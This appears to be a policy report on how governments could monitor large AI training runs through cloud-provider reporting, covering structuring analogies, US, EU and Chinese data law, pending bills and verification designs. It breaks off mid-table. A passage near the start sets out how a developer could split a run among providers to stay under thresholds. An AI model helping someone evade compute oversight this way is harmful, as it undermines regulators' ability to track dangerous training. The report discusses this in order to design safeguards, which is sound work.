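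Structuring is a crime even when the money is legal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and tried to pay part of it in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Within months, Congress removed the need to prove this. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that about nine in ten of the structuring seizures it had sampled involved legally earned money. Congress limited such seizures in 2019.

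An AI developer could split a training run between providers in two ways. It could run the parts at the same time, but the chips would have to exchange results over slow connections between distant data centres. Or it could train in stages, moving the unfinished model from one provider to the next, which avoids the slow connections during training. A model with a trillion weights, together with the data needed to resume training, might take up 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could move in about three hours.

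Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations equally among five providers, one after another:

10^26 ÷ 5 = 2×10^25 operations per provider

With 25,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier, each stage would take about 23 days and cost about $28 million. No provider would see a run above 10^26 operations, but each would see a very large customer arrive and then leave after three weeks, which is much more conspicuous than a $9,000 deposit.

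A lower threshold for keeping records would help. Banks must already keep and pass on certain details of transfers of $3,000 or more, well below the amount that triggers a cash report. A provider could similarly identify customers at 10^25 operations and report them at 10^26. Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, but in this example the customer would reach only 20% with each provider.

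To detect the whole run, someone would have to combine the providers' records. Banks can do this under section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act, which lets registered institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 had registered by the 2025 fiscal year, and over 65,000 of that year's SARs mentioned such sharing. Egan and Heim propose a similar arrangement for cloud companies. They suggest using private set intersection, which lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They also note that, according to federal antitrust agencies, well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. That statement does not cover customers' compute use, so providers would want similar assurances before sharing those records.

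Deciding which amounts to add together is also harder for computing than for cash. A cash report covers one business day, but a training run can last for months. A regulator that added up a customer's computing over a year would catch most split runs, but also many companies that had only run a popular chatbot. If splitting a run to avoid a report were an offence, prosecutors would have to prove intent, because developers also use several providers for ordinary commercial reasons.

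### Few customers, but no agreed warning signs

Compute reports would be easier to review than financial reports because far fewer companies would file them. About 335,000 businesses and other filers send reports to FinCEN, while BIS estimated that the core group of American cloud infrastructure providers numbers about 25. At a threshold near 10^26 operations, those providers might file a few dozen reports a year. Officials could read every report and call the customer.

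Under section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act, FinCEN sends banks the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the banks search their records for matches. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN made 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects, sent them to nearly 14,000 institutions and received 64,259 positive responses. A similar request about compute would need to go to only a few dozen companies. But a provider that confirmed someone was its customer would be disclosing a customer record under the SCA, so the agency asking would probably have to send a subpoena.

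Deciding what should count as suspicious is the harder problem. A suspicious activity report concerns a possible violation of the law, and training a large model is legal. Banks can also learn from decades of criminal cases, while nobody has a comparable collection of harmful training runs. FinCEN regularly publishes descriptions of how drug cartels, fraudsters and sanctions evaders move money, and banks use these to adjust their monitoring.

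Egan and Heim suggest some warning signs, such as unclear funding, internet addresses in a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than current leading models need. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, gives the example of a developer using far more compute than its stated project requires. Most of these signs concern who the customer is or whether it is telling the truth, so they could help find a sanctioned company hiding behind a start-up. But they would not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size, and a well-known developer training a dangerous model might show none of them.

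The cash report is therefore a better model for compute than the SAR. It depends on a number that the provider can calculate, and it does not imply that the customer did anything wrong. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of report in *Shultz*, at least against the banks' objections. But a reporting threshold needs to be updated. The cash threshold has been $10,000 since the early 1970s, which would be roughly $80,000 in today's money, so banks now report many transactions that Congress would once have considered ordinary. A fixed compute threshold would become outdated much faster. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that the compute used for leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, if a threshold were set just below the largest training run, the largest run three years later would be 8 to 64 times the threshold.

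## What happens when the customer or the data centre is abroad?

A European subsidiary of an American cloud company would probably break European law if it sent the US government regular reports naming the people behind its customers. It has more freedom to report on the customers themselves, especially if they agree. China forbids anyone on its territory to give locally stored data to foreign enforcement agencies without approval. The American CLOUD Act helps investigators obtain data from abroad in individual cases but creates no duty to report. The US government has made more progress by requiring customer checks as a condition of supplying chips.

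Suppose the German subsidiary of an American cloud company rents 25,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a company in Singapore. That is enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months. The Commerce Department wants to know who the customer is, who owns it and how much compute it uses. The department would need another way to get this information, because the 2024 BIS proposal left out foreign subsidiaries and would not have covered the rental.

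### Which customer details the GDPR protects

The GDPR protects information about identified or identifiable people, not companies, and its preamble expressly excludes a company's name and contact details. It protects people regardless of nationality. Because the subsidiary operates in Germany, a director in Singapore has the same rights over the subsidiary's files as a director in Munich.

Another EU law, the Data Act, covers much of what the GDPR leaves out. The two laws divide the Frankfurt records roughly as follows.

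| What Washington wants | GDPR | Data Act, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and registered address | No, unless the name identifies a person | Yes |
| Owners' and directors' names, birth dates and nationalities | Yes | No |
| Name and work email of the customer's contact | Yes | No |
| Log-in times and IP addresses | Yes, where they can be linked to an employee | Otherwise yes |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | No | Probably |
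| Training data and weights | Any personal data in them | The rest |

The GDPR therefore does not cover a monthly total of 18 million chip-hours, but it does cover a record that a particular engineer logged in at 3 a.m. This suits a scheme that only counts compute much better than a know-your-customer scheme, which has to collect people's names to find out who controls a shell company in Singapore.

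### Why an American duty is not a legal basis

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, and sending the data to a government counts as processing. One basis, Article 6(1)(c), covers processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, but Article 6(3) requires that obligation to come from EU law or the law of a member state. A company therefore can't rely on this basis to comply with an American regulation, even if the penalty for ignoring the regulation is heavy.

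The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered the alternatives in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). The guidelines rule out a contract as a legal basis for answering a foreign authority and treat consent as usually inappropriate when the authority is using official powers. A company could rely on a task in the public interest only if EU or national law provided for it.

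The remaining legal basis is the company's legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB accepts this basis only in exceptional circumstances. When it considered the CLOUD Act earlier, it concluded that people's rights would outweigh a company's wish to avoid American penalties. The subsidiary could reply that a director's name is often already on a public company register, and that disclosing it does little harm. This is a fair argument for answering one request about one customer, but it weakens as requests become routine or extend to home addresses and passport numbers.

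Collecting the details can also be a problem. According to EDPB guidelines, a business cannot rely on legitimate interests to gather and store data in case the police ask for it if the data is unrelated to its own commercial activity. A cloud company can justify checking who will pay a $140 million bill, but it would struggle to justify collecting the birth dates of the customer's engineers solely for a foreign regulator. The guidelines address crime, though, and BIS would be asking about lawful training runs.

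### Sending the data out of Europe

Even with a legal basis, the subsidiary needs a separate ground for sending personal data outside the EU. Under Article 48, a European company may treat a foreign court's judgment or agency's decision as binding only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which governments help each other gather evidence.

The EDPB reads Article 48 as covering official requests of every kind, including those from financial and product regulators, whether or not the company would be punished for refusing. The article does not forbid every disclosure that lacks a treaty, because the GDPR's other grounds for transfer remain available. But a request from the US government is not itself one of those grounds.

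A general reporting rule is arguably not a "decision" addressed to the subsidiary, so Article 48 might not apply. That would help the government very little, because the subsidiary would still need a legal basis and a ground for transfer. The most plausible ground is Article 49, which allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but EU or national law must recognise the interest. The EDPB interprets the article narrowly and associates it mainly with occasional transfers, whereas quarterly reports are regular.

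If prosecutors suspected someone of smuggling chips, they could ask the German authorities for help under a treaty. The EDPB advises companies to refer foreign agencies to that procedure where it exists. The procedure is of little use for finding large training runs, because such treaties generally deal with crime and the Singapore company may not have committed one. A subsidiary that ignored the transfer rules would risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

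### Asking the American parent instead

A US agency could send its order to the parent company in the United States instead of the subsidiary in Frankfurt. The EDPB considers this outside Article 48, because the order goes to a company in the same country as the agency. If the parent then asks its subsidiary for the data, the subsidiary is still making a transfer and must follow the rest of the GDPR.

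Sending personal data from Europe to an American company is easier to justify than sending it straight to the Commerce Department. In 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies that sign up to the EU–US Data Privacy Framework protect personal data adequately. European companies can send them data without further safeguards, though they still need a legal basis. The framework also lets a member company depart from its privacy commitments as far as necessary to meet American legal requirements.

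The parent may not need to ask, because a multinational cloud company can keep customer accounts and invoices from every country in one billing system. If the Singapore company's records are already in Virginia for ordinary business reasons, European law has much less practical effect on them. The main obstacle is then the Stored Communications Act, which probably bars the parent from voluntarily giving them to a US agency. Some providers now offer European clouds that keep this information separate. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, based in Brandenburg, has its own billing and usage-metering systems inside the EU.

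Routinely sending personal data to the Commerce Department could also endanger the framework. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A lower EU court upheld the current framework in 2025, and the losing side appealed.

### The Data Act and information about companies

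Article 32 of the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where access would conflict with EU or national law. The rules have applied since 12 September 2025, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

As under the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. If there is no agreement, and obeying would risk such a conflict, the provider may hand over the data only on three conditions:

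1. The foreign legal system requires the order to give reasons, be proportionate and be specific, for example by showing a sufficient link to particular suspects or infringements.
2. A foreign court can review the provider's objection.
3. That court can take account of the interests that European law protects.

A subpoena about one named company, with a court available to hear objections, might satisfy these conditions. A demand for information about every customer with more than 10,000 chips would have difficulty meeting the first condition, and a standing duty to report would almost certainly fail it. European and American law thus produce similar results through different rules, since the SCA also generally requires legal process for a particular case.

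Article 32 is weaker than it first appears, because much depends on whether disclosure would conflict with another law. The GDPR does not protect the Singapore company's chip-hours, but they may be a trade secret, since a rival could use them to estimate the size and timing of the company's next model. Disclosing them could break German trade secret law if the rental contract promises confidentiality. This is much less of a concern if the contract allows the provider to report chip-hours to BIS. The Data Act also does not affect voluntary data-sharing arrangements between companies and public bodies. A company can therefore agree to the disclosure of its own usage figures, but its agreement does not settle the GDPR rights of its owners and staff.

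The better reading is that the Act protects the Singapore company's data. It covers providers that serve customers in the EU, wherever the provider is established, and the Frankfurt subsidiary almost certainly has such customers. The chapter containing Article 32 applies to "any non-personal data" that such a provider holds in the EU. A data centre that served only customers outside the EU could argue that the Act does not apply to it.

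It is also debatable whether the provider's own usage log counts as protected data. The Act defines data broadly enough to include it, but Article 32 requires providers to inform a customer when a foreign authority asks for "its data", which suggests that the drafters meant customers' files. A cautious provider would treat both the log and the files as covered.

The procedure could slow even a lawful request. The provider may ask the responsible national authority whether the conditions are met, and must do so if it thinks the request may affect the national security or defence interests of the EU or a member state. It may refuse the request if the authority does not reply within a month. If it complies, it must hand over only the minimum data and tell the customer first. It may delay telling the customer only when the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is needed to keep the investigation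 effective, an exception that fits a smuggling case better than a general survey of training runs.

The European Commission proposed amending the Data Act in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) shows the amendments marked against the existing text. The main changes concern matters other than foreign access to data. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes lighter switching rules for smaller cloud providers and a plan to let European public bodies demand companies' data almost only in public emergencies. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, assumes that national authorities will continue to enforce the chapter containing Article 32. It would also let makers of connected devices refuse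 to share trade secrets with businesses exposed to countries that protect such secrets poorly. None of this suggests that Europe is about to make foreign access easier.

### EU rulings against blanket data retention

The Court of Justice has repeatedly stopped governments from making telecoms companies store everyone's communications data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that required them to keep records of calls and internet use for between six months and two years. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it ruled against a German law that required storage for only four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other traffic data. The court objected that such records allow precise conclusions about the private lives of people who are under no suspicion.

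These rulings mostly interpret the ePrivacy Directive, which covers publicly available communications services and not the renting out of processors. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court reached a similar result under the GDPR, holding that member states may not require hosting companies to retain personal data about their services in a general and indiscriminate way. A cloud provider that stores customers' files could well count as a hosting company.

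The same judgment allowed states to require the general retention of users' civil identity data, and of IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime. A German law requiring the Frankfurt subsidiary to keep its customers' names and monthly chip-hours would therefore probably survive a legal challenge. Names are the least intrusive category of data, and a company's chip-hours reveal nothing about anyone's private life. A law requiring the subsidiary to keep every employee's log-in history would be much more vulnerable to one.

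The rulings concern the laws of EU countries, so they affect the US government only indirectly. A German regulator deciding whether the subsidiary had a legitimate interest in reporting would know that the court distrusts data collection without suspicion, even when an EU country's parliament has voted for it.

### If the customer's parent is in China

Suppose the subsidiary now learns that the Singapore company belongs to a group in Shanghai. Two Chinese laws from 2021 affect what it can find out. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to provide data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law imposes the same ban on businesses that handle personal information.

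Neither article directly covers the records in Frankfurt, since they are not stored in China. The problem is the parent company's documents, such as its shareholder records and copies of its owners' identity cards. The parent may send these to a German cloud company if it follows China's ordinary rules on data exports, because the cloud company is not an enforcement body. But if everyone knows that the cloud company will forward them to BIS, a Chinese regulator could treat the transfer as a way around the ban. BIS probably counts as a law enforcement body, because the Chinese term also covers agencies that enforce administrative rules.

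In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company that breaks Article 36 up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and order it to suspend business. The fine is small for a large developer, but its managers live in China, where the authorities can punish them personally. Under China's 2021 blocking rules, the Ministry of Commerce can also order Chinese companies not to comply with foreign laws that it believes unjustifiably restrict their business with other countries.

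China may give its approval when it has something to lose by refusing. BIS had long depended on the Chinese Ministry of Commerce to arrange visits to Chinese companies that received American goods. In October 2022, BIS announced that companies it could not check would face tighter restrictions after fixed periods. The ministry helped to arrange visits, and that December BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off its list of buyers it could not verify. Those visits concerned goods that the companies wanted to keep buying. Beijing seems less likely to approve regular reports on how its leading AI developers use their compute.

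### What the CLOUD Act does and does not do

Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Dublin led to the CLOUD Act. American investigators had a warrant, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018, before the Supreme Court had decided the case.

A provider under American jurisdiction must now disclose customer records and contents in its possession or control in response to valid legal process, wherever it stores them. Whether the American parent controls its German subsidiary's records depends on the facts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*. A parent whose staff can open the Frankfurt customer database from Seattle would find it hard to deny control, while one that had deliberately removed its own access would have a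 better case.

The act extended existing legal process to records held abroad but did not create a new kind of process. If the SCA requires a subpoena for a customer's name stored in Virginia, or doesn't let a subpoena obtain the number of operations in a training run, the same limits apply when the records are in Germany. The US Department of Justice also rules out using SCA warrants for indiscriminate or bulk collection. A president who wanted regular reports from foreign data centres would need another source of legal authority.

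The provider can object that obeying would break German law. The CLOUD Act's procedure for challenging demands for contents applies only to countries that have an executive agreement with the United States, and Germany has none. The provider would have to rely on comity, a doctrine under which judges weigh the interests of both countries, the importance of the information and whether the government could get it another way. American courts often order disclosure despite a foreign ban, so the provider may have to choose which country's law to break.

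Executive agreements are meant to remove such conflicts by having each country lift its legal barriers so that the other's investigators can seek data directly from a provider. Daskal (2026) reports in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that only Britain and Australia have agreements in place, and that talks with the EU and Canada have stalled. Britain used its agreement to support a demand that Apple provide decryption, although the CLOUD Act does not allow such agreements to create decryption duties. Daskal wants Congress to explicitly forbid that use and to allow an agreement with the EU as a whole.

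An EU agreement would help a prosecutor investigating chip smuggling through Frankfurt, but it would not produce training reports. These agreements cover only serious crime and require legal process before a provider discloses data. They exclude administrative and commercial inquiries, such as a general survey of compute customers.

### Customer checks as the price of chips

The US government has more influence before the chips leave the country than after they arrive. It can allow their export to a foreign data centre only if the data centre agrees to check its customers. The data centre then writes the checks into its rental contracts, and customers who want to use the chips accept them, so no American agency has to serve an order on anyone abroad.

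The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China makes the buyer's customer checks part of the licence application. Under the Bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an approved data centre in another country could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, its operator had to open its security arrangements and customer base to American review.

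In agreements with the Gulf states, the host government also makes promises. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in 2024, the companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about how they would use the technology. In May 2025 the two governments announced a plan for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. They promised strong know-your-customer procedures and reserved the computing power for American cloud companies and other approved providers. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

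If the Singapore company rented its chips in Abu Dhabi instead of Frankfurt, the US government would be much more likely to learn about it. The operator would have promised to check its customers, and a host government that wanted more chips would have little reason to invoke its own data laws. But the governments have published few of the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether operators must report individual customers or just keep records for inspection. The threat to withhold chips also weakens once a data centre has all it needs, although most operators will want the next generation.

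The same method works only partly in Germany. A licence condition can lead the Singapore company to consent to reports on its own chip-hours, which deals with most of the Data Act problem. But it cannot turn an American requirement into a legal obligation under the GDPR, because the duty would have to appear in European or German law.

The EU took a small step in that direction in August 2025, when it said in a joint statement on trade that it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the United States. The statement is political and does not mention customer checks. An EU law implementing it could give European data centres the legal basis they lack for such checks, at least for those aimed at stopping chips from reaching the wrong users.

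### Does the November 2026 rule sharpen the conflict?

The new American rule, which requires a licence to supply certain data centres that serve Chinese-owned companies, raises the commercial stakes but avoids the worst of the legal conflict. Its threshold is low enough to catch the Frankfurt rental easily:

25,000 chips × 16,000 TPP = 400 million TPP, about 33 times the threshold

The subsidiary must therefore find out where its customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The GDPR generally does not protect this information because it is about a company. If the headquarters is in Shanghai, the subsidiary can turn the customer away or apply for a licence. BIS does not order the subsidiary to disclose anything, and the customer will usually cooperate because it wants the chips. Article 48 of the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act were written mainly for governments that demand data,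 and they fit poorly when a company volunteers information to get permission.

The rule also does not apply to other rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes it as narrowing, but not entirely overturning, the bureau's old position that cloud computing falls outside export controls. If the Singapore company has no Chinese parent, its rental does not normally need a licence, and Washington again has to ask for records that European law restricts.

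Even with a Chinese parent, the GDPR may still apply, because tracing ownership through several shell companies can require the names of individual shareholders. The subsidiary can probably justify collecting those names because losing its supply of chips would harm its own business, which is a better reason than wanting to help a foreign investigator. It needs a separate justification for sending them to BIS. If the licence also required monthly usage reports, or if BIS later demanded the subsidiary's logs to check its statements, the dispute would be much more like those that Articles 48 and 32 were meant to settle.

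The sales contract can also cause legal problems. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping compute for Chinese-owned customers separate from the rest. Sellers will also want written promises about whom a data centre serves. German trade rules forbid companies to sign a declaration that they are joining a boycott of another country, and a promise never to serve Chinese companies comes close to such a declaration. A promise to follow the applicable export controls is safer. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, but it lists only measures concerning Cuba and Iran, so it is not an obstacle here.

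The February 2027 deadline makes this harder for data centres that were already serving Chinese-owned customers. Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged. A German subsidiary in that position has to decide what to tell Washington about its past dealings before the courts have given much guidance on Article 32.

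## How could the law or the monitoring be redesigned?

Congress could make training reports lawful by adding one exception to the Stored Communications Act (SCA). A bill now in the House would add an exception, but only for suspected misuse by customers linked to adversaries of the United States. A government could also learn about many large runs without changing the SCA if developers reported their own runs and backed up the figures with usage statements signed by their providers.

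### The Cloud Security Act

On 30 June 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, introduced the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect a customer of misusing their services. A press release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), explains that a company now takes a legal risk when it reports something suspicious. The sponsors therefore accept Salgado and Litt's main objection to the 2024 BIS proposal.

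The bill amends the SCA's exceptions for both contents and records, so it seems to let a provider send Commerce a customer's code or data as well as the customer's name. A scheme based on chip-hours would not need the customer's code or data.

The bill's official title refers to "specified foreign entities", and the official record cites the tax code, which uses that term to deny some companies clean-energy tax credits. The tax definition includes companies and citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the businesses they control, but not American citizens or permanent residents. If the bill uses this definition unchanged, a provider could use the new exception to report a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, or a Chinese citizen on a student visa in Boston who rents eight chips, but not an American or British start-up, however much compute it rented.

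A provider that used the exception would not violate the SCA, so a customer could not sue it under that act. The customer might still sue for breach of contract. The official record lists no change to the SCA sections containing providers' other defences, so the bill does not appear to offer anything like the immunity that banks have.

Moolenaar said in the press release that the bill would "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but the release describes only voluntary reports. Gottheimer had drafted a mandatory version in January, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). It would have required American IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers and report any associated with a specified foreign entity to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. The draft had no SCA exception. A court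 would probably have enforced it anyway, because a later and more specific act of Congress can override an earlier one, while a BIS regulation cannot. But providers could not have been sure until someone sued.

The Cloud Security Act went to the House Judiciary Committee, and there is no sign that it has moved since. Smaller measures often pass as amendments to the annual defence bill. In July, the House Rules Committee (2026) listed the amendments that members could offer to that bill. Gottheimer led five of them, but none concerned cloud computing. If Congress does not pass the Cloud Security Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

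Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has more support. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips, including chips in the United States, which the November 2026 rule seems to leave out. It would help BIS stop a rental but would not settle whether a provider may report one, because it amends export control law, not the SCA.

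### How Congress made room for other reports

Online companies have had to report child sexual abuse images since 1998. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a company must report apparent offences to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after it learns of them. A large company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. Congress also created an SCA exception for reports to the centre, and passed a law that protects companies from lawsuits over their reports unless they act maliciously or recklessly. The company decides which details to include, such as the user's location or the image itself, and must preserve what it reports for a year.

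The number of reports depends heavily on how hard each company looks for these images. In 2023, the centre received more than 30 million reports from Meta's services and 267 from Apple, which scanned far less of what its users stored and sent. A duty to report large rentals should produce more consistent reporting, because every provider has to count chip-hours to bill its customers. A duty to report dangerous code would have the same weakness as the duty to report images, since a provider could avoid reporting by never looking.

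Congress took another approach in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that Congress wanted companies and government to share information about cyber threats and defences. The act lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator", such as the address of a server sending out malicious software, with the government or another company "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Those words override the SCA, state privacy laws and any other conflicting law, so Congress did not have to list each one.

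Sharing under the act is voluntary. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The act protects the company from lawsuits only if it follows the required procedures, which usually means sending electronic reports through a Homeland Security system. Agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity and other listed purposes, such as preventing deaths and prosecuting identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets. They generally may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities.

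A provider could not use this act to report a large training run, because training a model is neither a cyber threat nor a defence against one. It might be able to report a customer that was using rented chips to break into other computers.

The act is in force until 11 December 2026. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until the end of January (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). A spending law then extended it to September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*), and a further stopgap moved the date to December (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the act through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).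 Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

Some members of Congress already want to adapt parts of this law for AI. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed Senate Amendment 6561 to the defence bill, on collaboration over "adversarial threats and AI security risks". The amendment takes its definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 act. Nine House members from both parties introduced a bill with a similar title, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). If Congress passes a law to help AI companies share information about threats, it could add an SCA exception for cloud providers at the same time.

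### Permission or duty?

If the law permits providers to report but doesn't require them to, they can report what worries them, including things that no regulator thought to ask about. Because they face no penalty for not reporting, they have little reason to send thousands of useless reports to protect themselves, as banks do. A provider that reports by choice is also less likely to count as a government agent under the Fourth Amendment, although pressure from officials could change that.

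The lapse of the 2015 act offers some evidence of how much legal permission to share information achieves. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that sharing slowed but did not collapse (CNAS 2026). A security officer in the health sector saw companies become less willing to share critical threat information with the government, and a software industry representative said members were consulting lawyers more often before sharing. These are impressions from a few people who wanted the law restored. They suggest that legal protection matters mainly to companies that already want to share.

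If the law permitted reporting but did not require it, a provider might report a small company that pays through a chain of shell companies, but it would be unlikely to volunteer the training schedule of a developer that spends billions of dollars a year with it. The government could not infer anything from the lack of a report, because the provider might have missed the training run or chosen not to report it. Voluntary systems can also depend on a few participants. The Homeland Security inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the department's system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal contributor had stopped sharing them.

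A duty to report treats all providers alike, so a customer cannot avoid reports by choosing a discreet provider, and a provider can tell an angry customer that it had no choice. A duty costs more to enforce than a permission and is easier to challenge in court. For finding undisclosed large training runs, a duty triggered by a numerical threshold is clearly better, while a permission is better suited to odd behaviour that is hard to define in advance. Congress could enact both, limiting the duty to a few facts about very large rentals.

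### Writing a narrow exception

A narrow exception could borrow from both older laws.

| | Child-abuse reports | 2015 cybersecurity act | Possible exception for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Knowledge of an apparent offence | A cyber threat or a defence against one | A rental large enough for a run of a set size |
| Information | Facts of the case; the company chooses the details | Technical data, without unrelated personal information | Customer, ultimate parent, dates, type of chip and chip-hours |
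| Recipient | A private clearing house, which passes reports to the police | Other companies and the federal government | One office in the Commerce Department |
| Immunity | Broad, except for serious misconduct | For sharing that follows the act's procedures | For reports limited to the listed facts |
| Later use | Mainly investigating and preventing child exploitation | Cybersecurity and listed crimes | Monitoring large training runs and enforcing export controls |

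The exception can cover a short list of facts. The most important addition is chip-hours, which an agency probably cannot subpoena. Congress could leave out contents, the names of employees and the security practices that BIS wanted in 2024, but it might keep the name of an individual owner where a company has no corporate parent.

Congress would also have to choose a size. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours. A threshold of 10^24 would take a hundredth of that:

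69 million ÷ 100 = 690,000 chip-hours

690,000 × $2 = about $1.4 million

Many ordinary businesses and university laboratories place orders of that size, so the lower threshold would produce far more reports about customers of no interest to the government. Since any fixed threshold will go out of date, Congress could let BIS raise it but require a new law to lower it. Officials could then drop reports that had become routine, but could not gradually extend the scheme to small customers. However, better algorithms might make smaller training runs dangerous before Congress could lower the threshold.

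Which customers the law covers matters just as much. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act is a useful template for a law about foreign adversaries. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), it covers only infrastructure as a service provided to foreign customers connected with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Macau or Hong Kong. The limit to infrastructure keeps ordinary online software out of the law. A scheme aimed at dangerous models in general would have to cover American customers too, or it would miss most of the leading developers.

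Rules on what happens to a report after it is filed are easier to write than to enforce. A law could require the office to delete each report after two years unless an investigation needed it, and bar other agencies from searching the reports without a court order. It could also require the provider to send the customer a copy so that the customer could correct mistakes. An inspector general could publish how many reports arrived each year, who searched them and whether any led to action.

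An expiry date would force Congress to look at the results, but it would also stop the reports if lawmakers could not agree on renewal. CNAS writes that the expiry date in the 2015 act has produced "no productive reform and repeated lapses". An independent review on a fixed date would give Congress the same evidence without stopping the reports.

### Developers report, providers confirm

A government could avoid most of these problems by getting its information from the developer, as the EU already does. Providers could help to check the developer's figures in a way that needs no exception to the SCA:

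1. Every quarter, each provider gives its large customers a digitally signed statement of the chips they rented and for how long.
2. A developer that trains a model above the threshold reports the run to the agency and attaches its statements.
3. The agency checks each signature against a key that the provider has published. If the developer has changed a figure, the check fails.
4. Each provider separately tells the agency how many of its customers rented enough compute to pass the threshold, without naming them.

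In the first three steps, the provider gives records only to its own customer. In the fourth, the government receives a total, which probably does not count as information "pertaining to" any particular customer unless the provider has so few customers that the total identifies one.

Suppose the providers count nine very large customers but the agency has heard from only eight. The agency could subpoena the providers for names, though the providers might object that the answer also reveals usage. The mismatch may have a good explanation, such as a customer using its chips to run a chatbot rather than train a model, or two providers counting the same company. To reduce such confusion, the agency could ask every customer above the threshold to file, including those that trained nothing.

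The statements set an upper limit on how much training a developer could have done, but cannot show what it did with the chips. If a developer reports a run of 2×10^25 operations and its statements total 69 million H100-hours, it had enough compute for about five such runs, and the agency would have to ask what the rest was for. The fourth step matters because a developer could also leave out a provider.

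Invoices and digital signatures are both routine, so this design needs no new technology. It also needs a rule requiring developers to report, like the one BIS proposed in September 2024 but never issued. Developers that own their chips have no rental company to sign a statement, so the agency would have to inspect their records or hardware.

### Revealing only whether a run crossed the threshold

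Cryptography can reduce disclosure further when a customer splits its work among several providers. Suppose three providers have sold one customer enough compute for 4×10^25, 3×10^25 and 5×10^25 operations. Each provider splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Secret total |
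|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 9 | −7 | 2 | 4 |
| Provider B | −5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Provider C | 1 | 8 | −4 | 5 |
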